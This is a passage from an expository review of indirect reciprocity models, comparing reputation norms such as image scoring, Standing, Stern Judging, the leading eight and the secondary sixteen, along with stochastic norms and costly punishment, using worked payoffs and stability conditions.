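Under image scoring, refusing to help a bad recipient saves 1 point but loses 2.70. The other three norms meet the condition for different reasons. Under Simple Standing, either action toward a bad recipient earns a good reputation, so refusing does no damage. The discriminators' lead is only 0.05, which is the point they save by refusing, averaged over all meetings, since one recipient in twenty is bad. Under Stern Judging, ALLC players also lose reputation for helping bad recipients, which widens the lead to 0.185. Under Shunning, either action toward a bad recipient earns a bad reputation, so ALLC players give up points to help bad recipients and get no credit for it.

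Glynatsi and colleagues show that discriminators under a second-order norm need to meet only this condition and the corresponding one for good recipients to resist every rare action rule. Both conditions depend on the differences between verdicts, not their overall level, so a norm can be stable with almost any amount of cooperation. Shunning, for example, is stable here even though its followers help only half the time.

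Image scoring cannot meet both conditions, and neither can any other first-order rule. An observer who ignores the recipient gives the same reputational reward for helping, $R(C) - R(D)$, whether the recipient is good or bad. That reward would have to be greater than $c/b$ to keep out ALLD and smaller than $c/b$ to keep out ALLC. More errors don't help, since image scoring stops favouring ALLC only when observers get more than a third of their verdicts wrong, and ALLD can then invade directly.

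### How one failed act of help spreads

Suppose a group of discriminators starts with good reputations, and each member is donor once and recipient once per round. Ann means to help someone but fails, and observers mark her as bad. There are no other mistakes.

In the next round, Ben is the donor for Ann. He refuses to help her, as the action rule requires, and image scoring marks him as bad. Ann helps a good recipient and recovers her good reputation. In the following round, Cara refuses Ben and becomes bad while Ben recovers. Exactly one player is always bad, and the group loses one act of help, worth 2 points, every round. Under Simple Standing, Ben would keep his good reputation when he refused Ann, Ann would recover by helping someone, and the bad mark would be gone after one round.

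With repeated failures, the bad marks accumulate. If intended help fails at rate $e$ and observers never misjudge, a discriminator ends a turn in good standing only if the recipient was good and the help succeeded. The share in good standing therefore follows

$$h_{t+1} = (1-e)\,h_t.$$

At a failure rate of 5%, it falls from 100% to 60% after ten rounds, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. It approaches zero at any failure rate above zero, but more slowly when failures are rarer.

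Once all the discriminators are bad, ALLD is neutral, but a lone ALLC player does very well. It succeeds in helping 95% of the time, so it is in good standing 95% of the time, and discriminators try to help it whenever it is. Some of these attempts fail, but it still earns about 1.76 per round, while the residents earn zero.

*Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (Okada, 2020) calls the discriminator's predicament the "scoring dilemma". ALLC players are often called second-order free riders because they leave it to others to refuse help to defectors. The name fits their role here, although they give up more payoff by helping than any other players do.

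### From unconditional cooperators to defectors

ALLC does not replace the discriminators entirely. In a mixed population, only discriminators treat good and bad recipients differently. If they make up a share $z$, a good reputation is worth $bz$, and helping raises the chance of having one by $1-2\mu$. Helping therefore pays for itself when

$$bz(1-2\mu) > c.$$

In the running example this means $z$ above 37%, the same tipping point as in the contest between discriminators and ALLD. Above it, players who help more earn more, so ALLC does best, discriminators come next and ALLD does worst. Below it, the order reverses. At exactly 37%, all three earn the same.

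So ALLC spreads among discriminators until discriminators make up only 37% of the population. At that point the cooperation rate is 97%, and everyone earns 1.94 per round, almost twice what the discriminators earned alone. But a newly arrived ALLD player also earns 1.94, so defectors are no longer at a disadvantage.

Chance can then replace ALLC players with ALLD players while discriminators stay near 37%. The three types still earn the same as one another, but their average payoff falls, reaching 1.00 when ALLC and ALLD each make up about 31%. Selection corrects small changes in the share of discriminators while ALLC outnumbers ALLD, but amplifies them once ALLD is more common. A small fall in discriminators then leads to a population of defectors, while a small rise drives the defectors out and lets ALLC spread again.

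This version depends on errors. Without them, a population of discriminators and ALLC players has no members with a bad reputation, so the two types behave identically. ALLC can then increase only by chance, as it did in the first simulations of image scoring.

### The 1998 models and the condition $q > c/b$

Nowak and Sigmund confirmed the role of ALLC in those simulations by removing unconditional cooperators, after which cooperative periods lasted much longer.

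Their condition $q > c/b$ comes from a simpler model with two scores, in which nobody makes mistakes and a player's score records only their last act as donor. In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, and another round follows with probability $w$. A discriminator knows the recipient's score with probability $q$ and otherwise assumes it is good. ALLD players start with a good score and keep it until their first turn as donor, so in each round half of those who still have a good score lose it.

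Consider a donor deciding whether to help. Helping costs $c$. The good score then matters each time the donor is a recipient before their next turn as donor, which happens $w/(2-w)$ times on average. Each time, it brings an extra $b$ if the new donor is a discriminator (probability $z$) who knows the score (probability $q$). Helping pays when

$$b\,q\,z\,\frac{w}{2-w} > c.$$

If nearly everyone is a discriminator and the game lasts a long time, $z$ and $w/(2-w)$ are both close to 1, which leaves $q > c/b$. Nowak and Sigmund compare this to Hamilton's rule for help between relatives, in which genetic relatedness must exceed $c/b$. For shorter games, the average number of rounds must also exceed

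$$\frac{bq+c}{bq-c}.$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, that is 2 rounds if donors know every score, 5 if they know half and 11 if they know 40%. If they know a third or fewer, no number of rounds is enough.

The condition protects discriminators from ALLD but not from ALLC. The requirement on $q$ also disappears when an unseen act leaves the old opinion in place, as in Kim and Murase's first model. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, found the same in a model where reputations and help can take any value between zero and one.

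Nowak and Sigmund also simulated scarce information by having about ten random observers watch each interaction. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The number of interactions per person was the same at each group size, so the difference came from the smaller fraction of people who saw each act in larger groups.

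One version of their model has a surprising feature. Suppose every player is both donor and recipient in each of exactly two rounds, discriminators help everyone in the first round, and $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. If a few defectors enter a mixture of ALLC and discriminators, the outcome depends on the share of discriminators:

- Above 67%, defectors decline immediately.
- Between 50% and 67%, defectors increase at first, but discriminators gain on ALLC because they stop helping the defectors. The defectors then die out, leaving a larger share of discriminators than before.
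- Below 50%, defectors take over.

Frequent attempts at invasion can therefore protect cooperation, because each failed attempt in the middle range removes some of the ALLC players that defectors need. Defectors succeed only if they are absent long enough for discriminators to fall below 50% by chance. The middle range disappears when each round has the same chance of being followed by another, so this protection may occur only in games of fixed length.

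### The dispute over image scoring

In 2001 Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected that discriminators in the image-scoring model do not act in their own interest. The help a donor later receives depends on the donor's own score, not the recipient's. A self-interested donor should therefore help when their own score needs raising, whatever the recipient's score. Leimar and Hammerstein simulated a population divided into many groups connected by migration, and found that a strategy of staying in good standing usually beat image scoring. Their objection doesn't depend on ALLD players, since the strategies that undermine image scoring are ones that help.

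Nowak and Sigmund had already tried letting donors consider their own scores. Under one set of strategies, donors helped if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was low enough. This produced cooperation in 55% of interactions with full information and 57% with partial information. Under another set, donors helped if either condition held, and the figures were 70% and 80%, although unconditional defection was the most common single strategy. When donors considered only their own scores, cooperation fell below 0.1%. A good score is worth having only if other donors refuse people with bad scores, and Leimar and Hammerstein argued that image scoring gives no donor a reason to refuse.

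In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd examined the effect of errors. The title refers to a donor who refuses a good recipient and a donor who refuses a bad one. ALLD players refuse both kinds of recipient, while discriminators refuse only bad ones. Image scoring treats the two refusals alike, and Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that it cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once there are errors. They found that a standing strategy, which distinguishes the two refusals, is evolutionarily stable. The calculations above are consistent with these results, at least for public reputations. With errors, ALLC has a payoff advantage under image scoring, whereas in the error-free model it could spread only by chance.

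Standing needs more information than image scoring, because observers must know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. Nowak and Sigmund had raised this issue in 1998. They thought Sugden's standing rule was a good approximation to how human communities work, but warned that observers could mistake a justified refusal for an unjustified one, and that the mistake could spread. They preferred scoring because it was less demanding, and suggested testing the question with experiments.

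Hannelore Brandt and Karl Sigmund returned to image scoring in two 2005 papers. *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* starts from the two-valued score of the 1998 model, with donors and recipients meeting at random. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* studies competition among ALLC, ALLD and discriminators when intended help sometimes fails. Brandt and Sigmund accept that defectors cannot invade a population of discriminators directly, but that unconditional altruists can invade and "soften it up" for defectors. This produces various rock-paper-scissors cycles, and *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* reports that their form depends subtly on the errors.

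The two sides agree on most of the mechanism and differ more on what image scoring has to achieve. Image scoring is not evolutionarily stable under public assessment, but it may still produce a lot of cooperation. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, long periods of cooperation alternated with short periods of defection. The amount of cooperation depends on errors, and also on mutation rates and population size, which the stability conditions do not include.

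### Forgiving some defections

A later defence of first-order rules relies on Generous Scoring, which forgives a fixed share of defections. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that forgiveness helps discriminators keep cooperating with one another after errors, which makes them harder for ALLC to invade. But with too much forgiveness, ALLD can invade.

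The table shows how this works in the running example, with 5% assessment errors on top of the intended forgiveness.

| Defections forgiven | Discriminators earn | ALLC earns | ALLD earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (image scoring) | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 63% | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 75% | 1.87 | 1.85 | 2.18 |

With less than 63% forgiveness, ALLC earns more than discriminators, and with more than 63%, ALLD does. The exact figure is

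$$1 - \frac{c}{(1-2\mu)\,b},$$

which makes the reputational reward for helping equal to its cost. Any rare mutant then earns 1.85, including one that helps only bad recipients.

Glynatsi and colleagues call norms with this property equalizers. They also constructed a second-order equalizer, Cautious Scoring. Observers using it always approve of helping good recipients and always condemn refusing to help bad ones. They forgive 63% of refusals to help good recipients and approve of 37% of help given to bad ones. In the running example, every rare mutant earns a payoff of 1.00 under this norm, because only half the residents are in good standing. Norms can therefore equalize payoffs at quite different levels of cooperation.

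An equalizer is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. It isn't evolutionarily stable, because mutants tie with the residents. For Generous Scoring, the tie also holds only while ALLD is extremely rare. If ALLD reaches 10% of the population, a good reputation is worth 2.7 points instead of 3, because ALLD donors never help. Helping raises the chance of having a good reputation by a third, so a donor who helps gives up 1 point and gets back 0.9. ALLD players then earn 1.67 points and discriminators earn 1.58. ALLD must first spread by chance, but selection then favours it. Generous Scoring would therefore fail even Maynard Smith and Price's more permissive definition of evolutionary stability, which accepts a tie only if the residents do better once the mutants are more common.

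The right amount of forgiveness also depends on $b$ and $c$. If the benefit falls from 3 to 2.5 while observers keep forgiving 63% of defections, helping returns only 0.83 points and ALLD can invade at once. Being a little stricter gives some protection but allows ALLC to invade. At 50% forgiveness, ALLC spreads until discriminators fall to 74% of the population, when ALLD again earns as much as everyone else.

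### Simple records in a different game

In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* (2020), the economists Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky defended first-order information in another way. In their model, each player's record depends only on that player's own past actions, as in image scoring. Two players act at once in a prisoner's dilemma. Players enter with clean records and eventually leave, and the records contain errors.

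In these strategies, players count as good until their record reaches a set limit of defections. Good players cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, while players who have reached the limit always defect. The limit allows for some recording errors and some refusals of bad partners. An ALLD newcomer can exploit good partners only until its record reaches the limit.

The gain from defecting may depend on what the partner does. Suppose defecting gains 1 point against a partner who cooperates and 2 points against one who defects. If a recorded defection reduces future payoffs by 1.5 points, a player gains by defecting against a bad partner, who defects, but loses by defecting against a good one, who cooperates. The same penalty therefore gives players a strict incentive to treat good and bad partners differently, and observers don't have to judge whether a defection was justified.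 Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky found that simple records can support robust cooperation when defection gains more against defectors than against cooperators, and cannot when the reverse is true.

The donation game lies exactly between these two cases. Refusing to help saves $c$ whatever the other player does, so no single penalty can be large enough to protect good recipients and small enough to make refusing bad ones worthwhile. Strict stability is possible with simple records in some prisoner's dilemmas, but in the donation game a first-order norm can at best make payoffs equal.

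## Norms that excuse defection against the bad: the leading eight

First-order norms cannot keep out both defectors and unconditional cooperators in the donation game, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched for norms that can. They paired all 256 assessment rules up to the third order, which can depend on the donor's own earlier reputation, with all 16 action rules, giving 4,096 norms. Only eight kept cooperation high and stable under public assessment. Under all eight, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps a good reputation.

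### How the search worked

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested each norm against rare mutants using each of the 15 other action rules, allowing for implementation and assessment errors. A norm passed if cooperation stayed high and the residents earned strictly more than every mutant.

"High" needs a definition, since errors always cause some refusals. In *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, Murase, Kim and Baek (2022) require refusals to become rarer in proportion to errors, a definition they describe as consistent with the original search. If errors become a hundred times rarer, refusals must too. They rejected norms under which refusals fall only with the square root of the error rate, or tenfold in this example. In practice, they set the error rates at 0.1% and required at least 99% cooperation.

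Good and bad are only labels here. Swapping them throughout a norm gives a mirror image under which people behave identically, and each such pair counts as one norm among the eight.

### What the eight norms share

A third-order assessment rule has eight entries, one for each combination of the two reputations and the donor's action. The leading eight agree on five of them.

| Donor | Recipient | Donor should | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
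| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | good | help | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuse | free | good |
| bad | good | help | good | bad |
| bad | bad | depends on the norm | free | free |

The three free entries can each be good or bad, which gives $2^3 = 8$ norms.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
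| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad | help |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | refuse |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

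The last column follows from the two before it. Helping costs $c$, so a bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping restores a good reputation and refusing doesn't. This is true under L1 and L2, so their followers are contrite discriminators. Followers of the other six norms use the ordinary discriminator's action rule.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, described the successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Later papers usually list four principles:

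- Maintenance of cooperation: good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Identification of defectors: anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Justified punishment: good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Apology and forgiveness: bad donors who help a good recipient become good again.

When errors are rare, almost every recipient is good, so an ALLD player loses its good reputation on its first turn as donor and almost never regains it. A resident who loses their good reputation by accident regains it by helping once, on their next turn as donor.

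The free entries make little difference in this setting. If one player in a thousand is bad, two bad players meet only about once in a million interactions, so how observers judge them has little effect on the cooperation rate or a mutant's payoff. A good donor who meets a bad recipient can keep a good reputation by refusing and gives up no payoff, so the donor has no reason to help, whether or not observers would approve. With a 5% error rate, two bad players meet about once in 400 interactions, and the differences among the eight become easier to see.

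### The value of a good reputation

The 2004 search compared norms one at a time. Glynatsi and colleagues instead proved a theorem that covers any error rate and any level of cooperation.

Let $R(X,Y,A)$ be the chance, including errors, that observers call a donor with reputation $X$ good after action $A$ toward a recipient with reputation $Y$, and let $\Delta v$ again be the long-run value of a good reputation. A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if

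$$[R(X,Y,C)-R(X,Y,D)]\,\Delta v > c$$

in every situation where its action rule says to cooperate, and the left side is less than $c$ in every situation where the rule says to defect. There are four situations, one for each pair of reputations. The modeller no longer has to go through a list of mutants, because any mutant must depart from the residents in at least one of the four, and the theorem makes every such departure a loss.

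The remaining task is to find $\Delta v$. Three differences between a good player and a bad one determine it:

- $r$, how much more likely the good player is to receive help in a round;
- $p$, how much more likely the good player is to give help, and so to pay $c$;
- $s$, how much more likely the good player is to be good after their next turn as donor.

A good reputation is worth $br - cp$ in the current round. A fraction $s$ of the advantage survives into the next round, $s^2$ into the one after, and so on. Adding these up gives

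$$\Delta v = \frac{br - cp}{1 - s}.$$

Under a second-order norm with discriminators, every donor helps good players and refuses bad ones, so $r = 1$. Discriminators ignore their own reputation when deciding whom to help, so $p = 0$. Observers also ignore the donor's current reputation, so it doesn't affect the next one and $s = 0$. This leaves $\Delta v = b$, the same value as in the earlier calculations for Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

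Third-order norms can make a good reputation worth more or less than $b$. With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and no errors other than 5% assessment errors, it is worth 3.00 under L3 to L6. Under L1 and L2 it is worth 2.90, because the few donors in bad standing help everyone, including bad recipients. Under L7 and L8 it is worth 3.15, because donors who follow these norms keep their reputation when they meet a bad recipient, so good and bad reputations both last a little longer.

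The condition concerns single decisions, so it is also relevant to people who learn by trial and error. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* reports that learning agents who all start as ALLD can arrive at each of the eight action rules when observers already judge by the matching norm. As with image scoring, the rules persist if agents can always see reputations and give the next payoff a weight above $c/b$. Universal defection resists rare mutants, but we can infer little from that about a whole population learning at once.

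### Which of the eight tolerates the most error

Glynatsi and colleagues compared the eight norms across assessment errors, failed help and refusals that observers mistake for help. Staying (L7) remained stable over the widest range.

By the formula, if all three error rates are 25%, Staying needs a benefit of only 2.88 times the cost, compared with 3.56 for Simple Standing and Stern Judging, so it is still stable with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. Judging (L8) needs 2.99. If the only errors are in assessment, Staying has a small advantage. It tolerates an error rate of about 35%, compared with 33% for the two second-order norms.

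Under Staying, ALLD players get no credit for refusing bad recipients, but residents who lost their good reputation by accident also can't regain it until they meet a good recipient. With all three error rates at 25%, about 62% of residents are in good standing under Staying and 69% under Simple Standing, so the norm that is hardest to invade sustains somewhat less cooperation.

Other tests favour other members of the leading eight. Peña and colleagues found that, when assessment errors are rare and help never fails, only L2 is stable in every prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift game and stag hunt they considered. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, good donors who help bad recipients keep their good reputation, which lets ALLC invade in stag hunts.

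### Why a cooperative norm must excuse refusals

The search found that all eight norms justify defection against bad recipients. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, showed why with a short argument about very rare errors. The argument applies to deterministic norms, whose verdicts do not involve chance, and assumes that observers reassess only the donor.

1. Nearly everyone must have the same reputation. If good and bad players both stayed common, donors would regularly face all four pairs of reputations, and cooperation could be nearly complete only if they helped in every case. They would then be unconditional cooperators, whom ALLD can invade. One reputation must therefore cover almost the whole population, and we can call it good.

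2. Good donors must help good recipients and stay good when they do. Almost every meeting is of this kind, so otherwise either cooperation or the good majority would disappear.

3. Good donors must refuse bad recipients. Almost every donor is good, so if good donors helped bad recipients too, a bad reputation would cost nothing and ALLD players would save the cost of helping without losing anything.

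4. Bad reputations must die out. Suppose errors have left a small share $x$ of players in bad standing. In the next round, a share of about $x$ are good donors who meet a bad recipient, and another share of about $x$ are bad donors who meet a good recipient. If $A$ is what bad donors do toward good recipients, the new share of bad players, apart from fresh errors, is

$$x\,[1-R(G,B,D)] + x\,[1-R(B,G,A)].$$

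This is smaller than $x$ only if

$$R(G,B,D) + R(B,G,A) > 1.$$

5. A deterministic norm makes each of these two terms either 0 or 1 as errors vanish. Their sum can exceed 1 only if both equal 1. Therefore $R(G,B,D) = 1$, which means that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient must stay good.

The rest of the leading eight follows if bad donors are supposed to help good recipients. Bad donors would have no reason to help if refusing also restored their reputation, so $R(B,G,D)$ must be 0. Good donors also need a reason to help good recipients, so $R(G,G,D)$ must be 0 too. This fixes five entries and leaves three free.

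The fourth step depends on how strictly one defines nearly complete cooperation. In one variant of Shunning, a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whatever they do, while a bad donor who meets a bad recipient becomes good. For this norm, the sum is exactly 1. Bad reputations disappear only when two bad players meet, which happens less often as bad players become rare. With a 0.1% rate of assessment errors, about 3% of players are bad, compared with 0.1% under Simple Standing. With a 5% error rate, the figure is about 19%. This norm passes the stability theorem, and its cooperation rate approaches 100% as errors vanish, but the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the error rate, a pace that Murase, Kim and Baek ruled out. Peña and colleagues use a looser criterion that admits such norms, requiring that residents be judged good when two good players meet and in at least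 two of the other three pairings.

Ordinary Shunning, which also assigns a bad reputation to bad donors who meet bad recipients, satisfies the conditions of the stability theorem too, but its followers help only half the time. A norm can therefore keep defectors out without excusing any refusals, though with less cooperation.

### The secondary sixteen

In the proof, bad donors could either help or refuse good recipients, as long as observers restored their reputation afterwards. Murase and Hilbe found 16 more norms in which they refuse, and called them the secondary sixteen. These norms share the following entries:

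| Donor | Recipient | Donor should | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | good | help | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuse | free | good |
| bad | good | refuse | free | good |
| bad | bad | depends on the norm | free | free |

The four free entries give $2^4 = 16$ norms. The simplest is S16. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, the published version of Murase and Hilbe's paper, calls it Forgiver. Under Forgiver, a good player becomes bad only by refusing to help a good recipient, and becomes good again the next time they are the donor, whatever they do.

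This is very convenient for ALLD. Suppose an ALLD player starts out good and errors are negligible. It refuses a good recipient and becomes bad. On its next turn it refuses another good recipient, and observers restore its good reputation. It keeps alternating, so it is in good standing half the time and earns $b/2$ per round without ever helping. Residents earn $b-c$, so they do better only if

$$b - c > \frac{b}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b > 2c.$$

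Under the leading eight, ALLD earns almost nothing when errors are rare, and residents beat it whenever $b > c$.

| Benefit (with $c = 1$) | Residents earn | ALLD earns under the leading eight | ALLD earns under the secondary sixteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.0 | about 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.0 | about 0 | 1.50 |

The formula for $\Delta v$ gives the same threshold. Only the good player receives help, so $r = 1$, but only the good player incurs the cost of helping, so $p = 1$. Both will be good after their next turn, so $s = 0$. A good reputation is therefore worth only $b-c$, which must exceed the cost of keeping it.

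The leniency doesn't speed up recovery from mistakes either. If observers wrongly mark someone as bad under the leading eight, that person misses one act of help on average before regaining a good reputation. Under the secondary sixteen, the person misses one act of help and also withholds one, so each mistake causes two refusals.

Peña and colleagues found the same weakness in norms built on the "petulant discriminator", who refuses everyone while in bad standing and regains a good reputation by doing so. They compare this to honour cultures, where a person restores their standing by a hostile display instead of an apology. Other strategies can invade these norms in some prisoner's dilemmas, and for the donation game their condition is again $b < 2c$.

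Murase and Hilbe note that costly apologies are common in many cultures, and speculate that human norms may have evolved where the benefits of help were small relative to its cost. But people could have reasons to require apologies even when benefits are large, because the leading eight still leave ALLD with less and lose less payoff when recovering from errors.

None of the secondary sixteen is a second-order norm, because observers need to know the donor's earlier reputation. When a donor refuses to help a good recipient, they must judge the donor bad if the donor was previously good, but good if the donor was previously bad. Of all 24 norms, only Simple Standing and Stern Judging don't require that information.

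### Excusing refusals some of the time

The proof gives an all-or-nothing answer because it considers only verdicts of 0 or 1. In a stochastic norm, observers can instead approve of an action with some probability, and the condition from the fourth step,

$$R(G,B,D) + R(B,G,A) > 1,$$

no longer requires both terms to equal 1.

Murase and Hilbe illustrate this with a stochastic version of L2. A good donor stays good with probability $p_1$ after refusing a good recipient and with probability $p_2$ after refusing a bad one. A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good with probability $p_3$. Cooperation is nearly complete when $p_2 + p_3 > 1$ and stable when $b/c$ exceeds both 1 and $p_3/(1-p_1)$.

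One of their examples uses $p_1 = 0.3$, $p_2 = 0.5$ and $p_3 = 0.7$. Observers excuse only half of all justified refusals, yet the norm is stable for every $b > c$. This is partly because a bad reputation is harder to repair, which makes a good one worth $b/0.7$ instead of $b$. But bad reputations also spread further before they die out. One mistaken bad mark leads to $1/(p_2+p_3-1) = 5$ refusals, compared with one under the deterministic L2.

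If bad donors can always recover by helping, $p_3$ equals 1, and any positive chance of excusing a refusal is enough when errors are sufficiently rare. In practice, the minimum chance depends on the error rate. The next table shows the share of discriminators in good standing under a second-order norm that otherwise judges like Stern Judging, with assessment errors only.

| Justified refusals that observers excuse | Good standing with 0.1% errors | Good standing with 5% errors |
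| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (Shunning) | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 92% | 54% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 74% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 100% (Stern Judging) | 99.9% | 95% |

A community can disapprove of nine in ten justified refusals and still cooperate almost all the time if observers seldom make mistakes, but it needs to excuse most justified refusals if observers get one in twenty verdicts wrong.

Assigning reputations probabilistically can also make the secondary sixteen less generous to defectors. If a bad donor who refuses a good recipient regains a good reputation only 10% of the time, ALLD is in good standing about one round in eleven instead of one in two. The benefit then has to exceed only 1.1 times the cost. However, residents who lose their good reputation by mistake also recover more slowly, so each mistake causes 20 refusals instead of two. Murase and Hilbe describe a general trade-off in which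 rules that repair mistakes quickly tend to require a larger benefit of cooperation.

### When refusal clears the recipient

The proof also assumes that a player's reputation does not change while they are the recipient. Murase and Hilbe dropped this assumption and found 2,944 deterministic norms that sustain nearly complete and stable cooperation when errors are rare. Of these, 384 give a bad reputation to a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, which the proof rules out under its original assumption.

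All 384 norms give a bad recipient a good reputation once a donor refuses to help. The refusal moves the bad reputation to the donor instead of creating a second one, and the number of bad players can still fall when the donor later makes amends. ALLD benefits because it regains a good reputation, without doing anything, as soon as one donor refuses to help it. These norms therefore require $b > 2c$ or, in the versions where bad donors also refuse good recipients, $b > 3c$.

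Adding a similar rule to the leading eight can be useful. If observers restore a bad recipient's good standing after one refusal and still excuse the donor who refused, a mistaken bad mark causes only half a refusal on average, because the player can recover either by helping or by being refused help. The required benefit again rises from $c$ to $2c$.

### A third reputation

With only two reputations, a donor who loses a good reputation gets a bad one. Murase and colleagues added a neutral reputation and searched more than 33 billion norms. They found 2,067,861 that sustained cooperation at every benefit-to-cost ratio they tested from 1.1 to 10. About 28% of these only partially justify refusals, so a donor who follows the rules can still lose some standing.

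Under one example norm, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes neutral, and the next good donor refuses to help that donor. Murase and colleagues call this unfair punishment. The refusals stop there because a good donor who refuses a neutral recipient stays good. With error rates of 0.1%, the cooperation rate under this norm is 99.45%, compared with 99.80% in their example of a similar norm with full justification.

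## Costly punishment and cooperation in groups

In the models so far, a donor meets one recipient and either helps or refuses. Two extensions keep reputations public but change that encounter. In one, donors can also give up some of their own payoff to harm a recipient with a bad reputation, and in the other, they face several people at once. Both affect how well a norm resists ALLD and how readily it should excuse refusals.

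### Punishing instead of refusing

A donor who punishes pays a cost $\alpha$, and the target loses $\beta$. Suppose discriminators help good recipients and punish bad ones. A bad player then misses out on $b$ and also loses $\beta$, so Murase values a good reputation at $b+\beta$ instead of $b$. With $q = 1-2\mu$ as before, this behaviour is stable under a suitable second-order norm when

$$q(b+\beta) > c \quad\text{and}\quad q(b+\beta) > \alpha.$$

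The condition with $c$ gives donors a reason to help good recipients, and the condition with $\alpha$ gives them a reason to punish bad ones.

If a norm requires donors to punish bad recipients, refusing to help those recipients must usually damage a donor's reputation. Otherwise donors would refuse instead of punishing, because punishing lowers their payoff more. ALLD players therefore lose the good reputation they get under Simple Standing for refusing to help bad recipients.

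In the running example ($b = 3$, $c = 1$, 5% assessment errors), suppose punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by $\alpha = 0.5$ and the target's by $\beta = 2$. An ALLD player is in good standing 5% of the time, compared with 9.5% under Simple Standing, and is punished the rest of the time. Its payoff falls from 0.285 to −1.75 per round. Residents earn 1.775 instead of 1.90 because they sometimes punish one another by mistake. A player who helps good recipients but refuses to help bad ones without punishing them earns 1.575, which is also less than residents earn.

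Punishment also lowers the benefit needed to keep out ALLD, from $b/c > 1/q$ to

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{q} - \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

With these numbers, discriminators resist ALLD until observers get 40% of their verdicts wrong, up from 33%. The protection fails if donors lose more than $q(b+\beta)$ by punishing, or 4.5 points at a 5% error rate, because they would then rather lose their reputation than punish. If donors lose less by punishing than by helping, the norm must also assign a bad reputation to those who punish good recipients. Otherwise donors could keep a good reputation by harming people they ought to help.

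### The narrow range where punishment is efficient

Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested nine action rules under each of the 64 second-order norms that cover helping, refusing and punishing. They then asked which stable rule gave the population the highest average payoff. Punishing discriminators earn

$$(1-\mu)(b-c) - \mu(\alpha+\beta),$$

while discriminators who only refuse earn $(1-\mu)(b-c)$ under the best norms. Refusal therefore does better whenever it is stable, which leaves punishment useful only when $q < c/b$. At such high error rates, a large share of the people punished have done nothing wrong.

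In one of their examples, $b = 2$, $c = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$. The payoff formulas give the following results.

| Assessment error rate | Discriminators who refuse | Discriminators who punish | Everyone plays ALLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 27% | not stable | 0.055 | 0 |
| 30% | not stable | −0.05 | 0 |

Punishment gives the best stable outcome only at error rates between 25% and about 28.6%. Between about 28.6% and 37.5%, it still prevents ALLD from invading, but the population would earn more if everyone defected. Harsher punishment makes cooperation more stable, but mistakes then reduce payoffs more. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 2.5 eliminates the range in which punishment is efficient.

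A population can still be stuck with inefficient punishment for a long time. In a further simulation, Ohtsuki and colleagues let people move between a group that punished and one that only refused help, and adopt the norm of the group they joined. The more efficient norm spread quickly, but this result depends on people being able to compare groups and leave.

### Defections that go undetected

In the 2009 model, observers always see what the donor did, though they may then assign the wrong reputation. Punishment helps more when observers mistake some defections for cooperation. In that case, discriminators who refuse to help need $q\xi b > c$, where $\xi$ is the share of defections that observers recognise. Murase showed that discriminators who punish need $q\xi(b+\beta) > c$ and $q(b+\beta) > \alpha$.

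Suppose observers recognise only 30% of defections but make just 1% assessment errors, with $b = 3$, $c = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$. Under Simple Standing, residents earn 1.98 and an ALLD player earns 2.10, so ALLD invades. If residents punish, they earn 1.955 and ALLD earns only 1.45, so ALLD can no longer invade. Missed defections leave people with undeserved good reputations, so residents seldom have anyone to punish, and punishment lowers their payoff by only 0.025.

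Murase also compared environments with the same overall accuracy, $q\xi = 0.5$, at $b = 1.5$. Punishment was the most efficient stable option over a wider range of costs and penalties when more of the error came from missed defections and less from wrong verdicts.

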